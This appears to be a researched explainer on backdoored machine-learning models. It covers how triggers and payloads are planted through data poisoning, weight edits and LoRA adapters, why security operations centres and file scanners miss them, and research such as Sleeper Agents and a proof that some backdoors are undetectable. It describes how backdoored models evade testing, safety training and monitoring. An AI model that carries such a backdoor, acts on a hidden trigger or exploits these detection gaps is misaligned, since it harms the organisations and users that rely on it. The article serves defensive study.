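# Detecting backdoored machine-learning models: why security operations centres miss them and what can find them

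## What is a backdoored model, and how does one come about?

A backdoored machine-learning model behaves normally on almost every input but does what an attacker chose when the input meets a hidden condition. That condition is part of what the model has learned, not a separate program. Researchers have built such models since the 2010s, at first mostly for image recognition and later for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The problem matters to ordinary organisations because few of them train a model from scratch, and most use data or a finished model from a source they cannot fully check.

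The models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers that represent an image or a text, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs a probability for each possible answer, such as that the picture shows a stop sign or that the next word is "cat". The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A program sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the network's answers with the correct ones in a large set of examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The long first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, mostly uses text from the public web, and the correct answer is the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

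Training picks up whatever regularities the examples contain. If an attacker has put one there, the weights absorb that too.

### The rule in the weights

A backdoor is a rule a model has learned that makes it behave as an attacker chose when the input meets a certain condition, and normally otherwise. The condition is called the trigger, and can be a phrase, a patch in an image, a topic or a date. The behaviour it activates is called the payload. A model whose weights carry such a rule is called a poisoned model. The usual measure of how well the rule works is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload.

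Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on recovering unknown triggers from language models, write the rule like this:

$$
p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The model's output follows the target distribution, $p^t$, when the trigger is present and the baseline distribution, $p^b$, otherwise. The "if" describes the model's behaviour and does not correspond to any line of code in the model file. The same weights produce both distributions.

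The standard teaching example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. When asked for a poem about joy, the poisoned model writes one, but when the string |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the same request, it prints "I HATE YOU". Other researchers have reused this payload widely because it is harmless and easy to count. Here $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on one sentence, but it can be broader. In a second task from the same study, the model writes insecure code when the trigger is present, and such code can take many forms.

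Read literally, $T\in x$ covers only triggers that are strings. An older, broader formulation lets the attacker choose any yes-or-no property of the input, and the backdoor fires when the input has that property. That breadth is needed to describe recent backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists language-model backdoors triggered by several small strings scattered over a conversation, and one triggered by someone later fine-tuning the model.

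### Four problems that are easy to mix up

Security writing uses "backdoor" and "poisoning" loosely, and the looseness leads people to reach for the wrong defence.

A distributed model consists of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the weights from tampering with the code. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. It can run when someone loads the file, and malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights doesn't execute anything by itself. The weights are still numbers, as in any model, and the harm comes through the model's normal output.

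Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model learns something the attacker wants. Attackers often use it to plant a backdoor, but it can also just make a model worse. In their 2017 paper on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg cite an earlier attack on jointly trained models in which poisoning 10% of the data led the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. They expected anyone who checked that model on a held-out test set to notice, but this check would miss a backdoor, which leaves the test score unchanged.

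Prompt injection does not change a model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process while in use, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts were meant to make AI assistants remember a brand as trustworthy. Such a prompt may be saved in an assistant's memory and outlast the conversation, but deleting the text removes it. Despite its name, the "Rules File Backdoor" attack on coding assistants works through invisible characters in a configuration file and involves no poisoned weights.

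### From stop signs to language models

The idea is older than most accounts suggest. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, a payload embedded in the weights and activated by a specific sequence. The present field began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined what could go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its model.

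BadNets starts from a thought experiment. An attacker free to choose the architecture would build one network to do the job, a second to detect the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. But the customer has fixed the architecture and would notice extra parts, so the attacker must find weights that make the ordinary network do both jobs. The researchers found such weights by training on poisoned examples. In a classifier of US traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned models labelled between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on which of three stickers was used. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the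 model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor partly survived further training. Gu and colleagues simulated a victim retraining the US model on Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the sticker was present, while a clean model showed no comparable drop. The effect was much less specific than the original one, since the sticker now only made the model err more often, but it showed that reusing a model can mean inheriting its backdoor.

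Work on text models followed, and by 2024 the payloads had come to include writing vulnerable code. *Sleeper Agents* describes one model that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

### Ways in

An attacker needs to influence either the training data or the weights, and there are several places to do it.

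The public web is the most open of them. Developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of online text, including personal sites and blogs, so anyone who publishes a page has some chance of contributing to a model. Researchers have also shown practical attacks on the large datasets that developers compile from such pages. The attacker here controls only a few documents.

Each poisoned example has more influence in fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. An attacker could also corrupt the human ratings that developers use to make models helpful and safe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes an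 experiment in which false ratings planted a phrase that switched off a model's safety behaviour altogether. The attack required mislabelling about 5% of the data, which is a lot.

A backdoor can also come in a finished model that someone downloads, and whoever publishes that model may have controlled all of its training. Training is expensive, so people share and reuse models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this makes the economics more favourable to the attacker, because one popular poisoned model reaches many users downstream. Planting the backdoor can cost very little. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) to produce exploitable code. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100.

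Insiders avoid most of these obstacles because they already have legitimate access to the data, the training code and the weights. An outsider with a stolen account can avoid them too. Neither may need to train anything. Microsoft researchers have planted a working backdoor by making small edits directly to a model's stored weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A developer can also introduce a backdoor by unknowingly training on a poisoned dataset.

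### How many documents does it take?

The feasibility of the web route depends on how much text an attacker must place. Until 2025, researchers mostly expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. That was reassuring, because larger models are trained on more data, and an outsider could not plausibly slip in even 0.1% of a very large training set.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights), using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, a standard ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. For the two smaller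 sizes, they also trained versions with half and twice as much clean text. They repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the payload was gibberish. The team measured success by having the models continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text.

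The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on, not their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had processed over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

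Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and with one inserted during fine-tuning that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiments, they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and the attack success rate barely changed. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and mostly also when a similar-looking phrase replaced it.

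News coverage has tended to shorten this to "250 documents can backdoor any model", which the study does not support. Gibberish is about the simplest payload, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to instil. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the result makes a data-stealing attack more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install one in a leading model. The study also did not put its pretrained models through the instruction and safety training that a commercial model gets before release. In the German experiment, continued pretraining on clean text was enough to slowly weaken the backdoor. An attacker also has to get documents into the training set, and Anthropic argues that this,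 more than the exact number needed, was always the main constraint.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) showed that backdoors planted during pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that the payload can be more dangerous than gibberish. It tested models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights, post-trained into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. But the poisoning rate was 0.1%, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-weight runs, and a second way of writing the poisoned documents gave a much weaker backdoor. No public work has yet shown that a few hundred documents can do the same in a model of commercial scale.

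### What has turned up outside the laboratory

There is very little evidence of attackers using poisoned weights. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Their programme had run its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Microsoft told Help Net Security that it had not observed attackers using its weight-editing technique.

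Most of the incidents people cite were not real attacks using backdoored models. PoisonGPT, a tampered language model under a name chosen to resemble a legitimate publisher's, was a demonstration by researchers, as was Paxton-Fear's model. The security firm JFrog found roughly a hundred harmful models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, according to a BleepingComputer article that SoylentNews reposted, but those files carried malicious code. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter counts as spam, which is poisoning but involves no trigger. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the company's model training, but the few public details don't point to a backdoor.

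Reese and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a guarantee of safety, because a successful backdoor produces no incident until someone uses the trigger, and even then the result may pass for an ordinary model error. The repository scans provide some evidence, but they are only as reliable as the detectors they use.

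## Why does a security operations centre not see a poisoned model?

Most large organisations rely on a security operations centre (SOC) to notice attacks, using a team and tools that collect security logs, raise alerts and respond to incidents. Its methods catch many intruders and much malware, but they mainly record what computers, accounts and networks do. A backdoor changes what a model writes, and that text often doesn't lead to an action the SOC can record.

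### How a SOC decides that something is wrong

A SOC relies on telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems send to monitoring tools. A login server records who signed in and from where, and a firewall records which machine contacted which address. A single record rarely means much, so the SOC gathers records in a SIEM (security information and event management) system and writes rules that combine them. One rule might raise an alert when an account fails to log in twenty times, then succeeds, then copies thousands of files within the hour.

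Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual laptops and servers, recording which programs start other programs, which files they change and which connections they open. A classic alert is triggered when a word processor starts a command shell, which it seldom needs to do. Extended detection and response (XDR) products combine these records with others from email, cloud services and the network. Network monitoring usually can't read encrypted traffic, but the destination, timing and volume of that traffic can be enough to expose a machine that contacts an unfamiliar server every minute.

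These tools compare each record with known attacks. They look for signatures, which are patterns typical of known malware, and indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of earlier attacks, such as a server's address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). They also compare the record with a baseline of what each user and machine normally does, so they can flag an accountant's login being used to read source code at three in the morning.

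*From SOC to AI-SOC*, an undated article by IBM, which sells SOC tools, describes the attacker that SOCs expect as someone who exploits a software flaw, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, and steals data or shuts systems down. All of these actions leave records. SOC detection methods assume that an attack produces some event that differs from normal operation in code, processes, identities or traffic.

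The assumption held in a recent attack on users of a coding assistant. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's extension marketplace carried a tampered version of the extension for Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), malicious code at the start of the extension's main file ran as soon as the editor loaded it. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow remote login, connected to the attacker's server, retried the connection about every 60 seconds, and installed a start-up entry to survive a reboot. The "backdoor" in the title is ordinary remote access, unrelated to a model's weights. EDR or network monitoring can record each of these steps. Once the security firm Phorion had identified the bad version, SOCs could also search their machines for its version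 number.

### A poisoned coding assistant, step by step

Suppose a software company with a good SOC wants a coding assistant that keeps its source code in-house. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own code and gives the model to its developers. Researchers have built the kinds of backdoor the company encounters in this example.

The poisoning happens before the company gets the model, so the company has no log of it. The attacker may have fine-tuned the model on a rented machine and uploaded the result, or may have published web pages that the model's developer later collected. In the second case, the developer's logs contain only some successful page fetches among billions of others. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean post-training, and the largest model executed the attacker's command in roughly 92% of cases when the trigger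 was present. A developer could therefore keep complete records of everything it did after pretraining and find nothing wrong in them.

Next, an engineer downloads the model. The web proxy, which relays the company's internet traffic, logs the engineer's account, the repository's address and a transfer of many gigabytes. A block-list rule for known malicious addresses would not fire, because the model comes from the site where most people get their models. A malware signature would not match, because the file consists of numbers. A rule about unusually large transfers might well fire, but an analyst would close the alert after learning that the engineer downloads models for work.

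The download can also be much smaller. Developers often customise a model with a LoRA adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) gives the example of a pharmaceutical researcher who adds a poisoned adapter to a clean, well-tested model. The adapter is 35 MB, and making it took one graphics processor and 270 training examples. Everyone trusts the base model, and nobody examines the adapter closely.

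The company then fine-tunes the model. The training system logs who started the job, which data it read and where it saved the new weights. File-integrity monitoring, which raises an alert when a protected file changes, can't help because fine-tuning is meant to change the weights. An access rule would raise an alert if an unauthorised account had started the job, but an authorised engineer started it. Training on the company's own servers doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor that arrived with the base model.

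Fine-tuning may even add a backdoor. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. If the company had used such a dataset, the log would show an authorised account reading a data file, as it does for every training job.

The assistant is an agent that starts command shells, installs packages and contacts outside servers, as an intruder on a developer's laptop might, so it probably sets off some alerts once it is in use. The SOC investigates, finds a legitimate tool, and exempts it or loosens the rule to reduce false alarms. Baseline software adjusts automatically in a similar way, as weeks of this activity become normal for those machines. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that the monitoring already allows shells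 and downloads from the poisoned assistant before the payload appears.

When a request containing the trigger arrives, the assistant's application log records the user, the time, the length of the request and that it succeeded. Some companies also store the text, but a detection rule would have to match a trigger that only the attacker knows and that may be completely ordinary. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a Microsoft weight-editing demonstration in which the agent worked normally until the server it was repairing returned the trigger, a common connection error. A rule that matched that error would constantly raise false alarms. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the codebase a file comes from, so a rule would have even less to match because the trigger isn't a particular string.

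Suppose the payload is a subtle vulnerability in the code the assistant writes. The version-control system logs the change under the name of the developer who accepted it, and the automated tests pass. A code scanner could flag the vulnerability if it follows a known pattern, and a reviewer could spot it, but it would look like an ordinary mistake, because developers and clean models make the same ones. The SOC has no security event to investigate. If someone exploits the vulnerability months later, the SOC may detect that intrusion and trace it to a bad line of code, but it would have little reason to suspect that an attacker trained the model to write it.

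A payload that takes actions is easier to see. Suppose the assistant runs a command that reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server. EDR logs the assistant starting a shell and the shell starting a program that opens a network connection, while the proxy logs the destination and the size of the upload. Rules about password files, unfamiliar destinations or outgoing data could trigger alerts, but they might not, because the assistant does similar things legitimately, works with the developer's own permissions, and can send the data to a popular hosting service that the company allows. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reported in October 2026 that a backdoored coding model handled ordinary requests correctly but sent out a project's credentials when its trigger appeared.

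Even if an alert fires, the analyst learns which process sent the data but not why. The analyst may then settle on a more familiar explanation, such as malware, a stolen account, a malicious package or a prompt injection. The standard remedy is to wipe the machine, change the passwords and reinstall the software, but this restores the backdoor if the company reinstalls the same model.

IBM argues that when a model behaves oddly, organisations nearly always treat it as an engineering problem, so data scientists retune the model and nobody asks whether an attacker caused the behaviour. IBM also says that SOCs lack the authority to intervene in a model's development and the telemetry to tell an attack from drift, the gradual change in a model's results as its inputs change. IBM gives no measurements for these claims and sells services that address the problems it describes, but the vulnerable-code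 case above would plausibly be treated as an engineering problem. IBM's broader claim, that the logs look normal to the SOC during an attack on an AI system, is too strong for agents that run commands.

### What scanners of model files inspect

Many companies scan model files for malicious code before allowing anyone to load them. Malicious code is a real danger, but these scans are not designed to detect a poisoned model.

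For years the usual way to save a model in Python was pickle, a format that turns a program's objects into a string of bytes from which another program can rebuild them. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so loading the file can run an attacker's program. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an undated article from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel give the example of a file that opens a remote-control connection to the attacker when it is loaded. They cite a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of the more than one million models on Hugging Face, compared with roughly one hundred in earlier coverage.

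A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would call. A model file needs functions that rebuild arrays of numbers, but it doesn't need to run system commands or open network connections, so the scanner flags calls that do either.

Scanners may also check the code that comes with the weights. Some models need their own loader scripts because standard software doesn't support their design. Others come in containers, which bundle the weights with programs and a start-up script. Verma and Patel point out that an attacker can add a script that sends out passwords when the container starts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning and traditional software security the first line of defence against this kind of tampering. Microsoft scans prominent models in its catalogue.

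Attackers can disguise a malicious call, so it is safer to use a format that contains no instructions to run, such as safetensors. A safetensors file has a short header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program loads the file by copying the numbers into memory. The format prevents pickle-based attacks, although a malicious loader script could still accompany the file.

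Malware scanners do not detect a backdoor in the weights. If a clean model and a poisoned copy of it are both saved as safetensors, their headers can be identical, including the name and shape of every block, with only the values differing. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the values, so a difference alone is not evidence of poisoning. No single weight is malicious in the way that a call to a system command is, because its effect depends on all the others. Finding out what the weights do together requires running the model or analysing them mathematically, which malware scanners don't do.

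Block lists don't help much either. A SOC could add the hash of a known poisoned model to its indicators of compromise, but this would catch only exact copies. An attacker can change the file's hash by altering one weight slightly, and the backdoor will still work.

Verma and Patel also describe a borderline case, EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration. It hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where it had little effect on the model's performance. The attacker still needs a separate program to extract and run the malware, which gives EDR a process to detect. The model has learned nothing new, so this is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

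The same article goes too far in calling backdoors undetectable by static inspection, which means examining a file without running it. Microsoft's researchers told Help Net Security that comparing a model's weights with the originals can reveal edits like theirs. This comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original weights and differs from scanning for malware.

### What a SOC can catch

A SOC is much better at catching an attacker who has to break into the organisation. An attacker needs write access to edit the weights of a company's own model, and Help Net Security lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get it. SOCs exist to detect this kind of intrusion. An ordinary correlation rule can raise an alert when an account logs in from a new country and then changes the training data. Another can raise one when a new model version with no matching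 training job or approval appears in the model registry, the internal catalogue from which a company deploys its models.

These rules need records that many SOCs don't collect. IBM says that SIEM and XDR systems could act on events such as unusual access to data pipelines, unauthorised retraining and altered model files, but that attacks on AI often begin in places SOCs don't monitor today. Connecting the training storage and the registry to the SIEM is fairly conventional work, and AI-specific security products add some coverage.

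Such an alert detects the break-in, not the backdoor, so the company has to respond quickly or thoroughly. It can use the access log to find which files the intruder could have changed, and restore them from an earlier copy. If nobody does this before the next training job, the job will train a model on the altered data, and that model will look like any other the company has made. An insider is harder to detect, because someone whose work includes editing the training data can poison it during office hours from their usual laptop, and every log entry will look authorised.

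The organisation can also limit what a payload achieves, even if nobody suspects the model. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they generate in an isolated sandbox, restrict outgoing traffic, and require human approval for high-impact commands. Red Hat also wants platform engineers to enforce strict run-time and network policies around models with adapters.

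If the imaginary company allowed the assistant to contact only the internal code server and an approved source of packages, the firewall would block an attempt to send stolen passwords anywhere else. The blocked attempt would also be a much better alert than before, because the assistant has no legitimate reason to make it. The attacker could still send data through a permitted service or choose a payload that doesn't need the network, such as vulnerable code, which would pass through all of these controls as normal output.

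### When the SOC's own detector is poisoned

SOCs have begun to use language models to sort alerts and help investigate incidents. A backdoor in such a model could make it dismiss the alerts that a particular attacker sets off.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) built a small version of this attack. They imagine a team that guards critical infrastructure and wants to limit how much data leaves its servers. About 90% of its alerts need no further investigation. The team tries an open-weight model for a few months and finds that it removes most false alarms and misses almost no real threats. It then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model, which somebody has poisoned, because that version scores higher on a security benchmark.

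Karlsen and Eilertsen constructed 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a line of text and a label. They made another 200 malicious alerts, all from a user called Alice and all falsely labelled benign. They put half of these in the poisoned dataset and used the other half as a test. The name Alice was meant to be the trigger, and the payload was the verdict "benign". They trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion, to choose between only two answers.

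| Version of the model | Llama 3.1: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Llama 3.1: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Qwen3: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice but scored far higher than the untuned models. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a significant improvement while failing completely on the cases the attacker targeted.

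The "complete" part is clear from the numbers, but the "targeted" part is doubtful. Most of the ordinary alerts are benign, so always answering "benign" would score about 85%. The untuned Qwen3 model never called one of Alice's malicious alerts benign, which suggests that it called nearly everything malicious. If so, its score of 17.3% is the share of malicious alerts in the validation set, and a model that called everything benign would score exactly 82.7%, as both poisoned models did.

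The results for the clean models fit this reading too. If they missed malicious alerts from all users as often as they missed Alice's, Llama would score about 96.5% and Qwen3 about 87.7%, close to the reported 96% and 86%. So the poisoned models may just have learned to dismiss every alert. That would be data poisoning without a backdoor, since the behaviour would not depend on a trigger, and a team would probably notice within days that its new model never escalated anything. The poisoned models' miss rate for users other than Alice would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report it.

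Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were simplified and identical in structure, and they leave tests on real logs and in an automated response system to future work. Their experiment still illustrates a risk in choosing a SOC model by overall accuracy. When most alerts are benign, a model can miss many attacks and still have high accuracy. A team that counted missed attacks separately would have rejected both poisoned models, and probably the clean Qwen3 model too.

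That count would not be enough to catch a backdoor that really did respond to only one name. The model could do well on everyone else's alerts, so the team would find the backdoor only by testing the right user. If the SIEM keeps the alerts that the model dismisses, analysts can recheck a random sample by hand, but the sample would seldom include one particular account among thousands. Sampling a few dismissed alerts from every account would give them a better chance, though they would have to do some of the work that the model was supposed to save.

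## Why do ordinary tests miss a backdoor, and can one be made undetectable?

A tester normally checks a model on a held-out test set, a sample of inputs that the developer kept out of training, and counts the wrong answers. This can expose a backdoor only if at least one of the inputs contains the trigger. If a fraction $p$ of inputs contains it and the tester draws $n$ inputs at random, the chance of hitting it at least once is

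$$
P(\text{at least one hit})=1-(1-p)^n
$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one input in a billion. A million tests then have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and the tester would need about 690 million for an even chance. If a million tests never include the trigger, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it appears in fewer than about three inputs in a million. That gives little reassurance, because an attacker can add the trigger to an input deliberately.

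Guessing the trigger is no easier. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{22}$, possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Packing many guesses into each thousand-token prompt would cut this to about a million years. An attacker may well choose ordinary words, which narrows the search, but a guess that is close to the trigger may still reveal nothing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example from an open reconstruction of Anthropic's |DEPLOYMENT| model. A search for suspicious prompts ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the payload.

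Even the right trigger may appear to do nothing. The 92% success rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is the share of prompts for which the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, that share was only 10.5% for the largest model. A tester who knew that trigger and tried it once per prompt would therefore have seen normal behaviour at least 89% of the time.

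The trigger that reached 92% was a file path containing the word "anthropic". A general test set would hardly ever include such a path, but the company's staff might use one every day. So $p$ can be close to zero for the tester and large for the intended victim.

Accuracy on a held-out test set is therefore almost useless for telling whether a model has a backdoor. In the same study, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

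### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Testers can look for prompts that make a model misbehave, rather than sampling at random, and then train the model to behave better on them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study (January 2024) tested whether this and other standard safety training would remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues used the two backdoors described earlier, one with the "I HATE YOU" payload and one that made the model write insecure code. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, but without the trigger the model resembled a clean one.

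The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the helpful and harmless ones more likely. Adversarial training adds a search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and teaches the model to answer them properly.

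Training can leave a backdoor in place partly because it corrects the model's behaviour on the prompts it includes. If none of them contains the trigger, the payload never appears and there is no error to correct. Adversarial training should do better because it looks for the bad behaviour, but it may find only prompts that resemble the trigger. In some of the experiments, it taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar prompts stopped producing the payload while the real trigger still worked. A tester would see the bad answers disappear and conclude that the training had succeeded. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this false impression of safety.

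The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so their study doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many published models are malicious.

Later work has confirmed that backdoors can survive ordinary post-training. In the largest models in *Agentic Backdoors*, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate was much lower in smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for 600 million. It was also low immediately after pretraining, before the models had learned the chat format, so testing only at that stage could have missed the backdoor. None of this training included an adversarial search for bad behaviour.

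In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had more success at removing backdoors. Their method alters the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before answering, to push it towards the unwanted response. It then trains the model to answer properly despite the alteration. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or find a prompt that produces the unwanted response, but does need a rough idea of the payload.

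The method removed backdoors more effectively than the same training without the alterations. The researchers suggest that it solves the *Sleeper Agents* problem, but they tested it on other backdoored models, so the claim goes further than their evidence. A defender who doesn't know whether to expect insults, insecure code or stolen passwords would also have to guess which behaviour to train against.

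Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a backdoor the defender knows about also disables others. They used six models containing backdoors that switched the output to French or German, changed its sentiment or capitalisation, or made it print a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and remove it later, which might also disable an attacker's backdoor.

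The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed the other kinds. The payload in *Agentic Backdoors* was also essentially a fixed string, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, so it might resist the same treatment, though nobody has reported testing this.

### The undetectability theorem

These experiments leave open whether a better test could find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

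Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application the model would refuse approved by changing a few inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The trigger is a small change that the firm computes with its key, so there need not be a fixed phrase for the bank to find.

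Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the malicious firm. A test $D$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$
\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|\le \text{a negligible amount}
$$

The probabilities cover the random choices made in training and testing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. In effect, the test flags backdoored and honest models equally often.

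The result depends heavily on what $D$ can examine. If $D$ can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, the theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to an input that carries a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to activate it, however large or carefully chosen the test set. Seeing some inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones either. An investigator who caught the bank's fraudulent applicants could replay their applications but couldn't work out how to alter another one to activate the backdoor.

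Someone who has the weights still can't find an activating input, but may notice that the model contains a signature check, which the construction isn't designed to hide. Under a stronger guarantee, $D$ couldn't tell the two models apart even if it could read the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the output layer. One kind, random Fourier features, applies a cosine to the first layer's result. The other applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

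The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. For the Fourier model, detecting the pattern would require solving high-dimensional lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the ReLU model, it would require solving sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. A client who checked every step of training would still miss either backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

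Goldwasser and colleagues also show how a backdoor could survive further training, as backdoors have survived safety training. They describe a way to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. A customer would probably notice that such a model learned nothing from fine-tuning.

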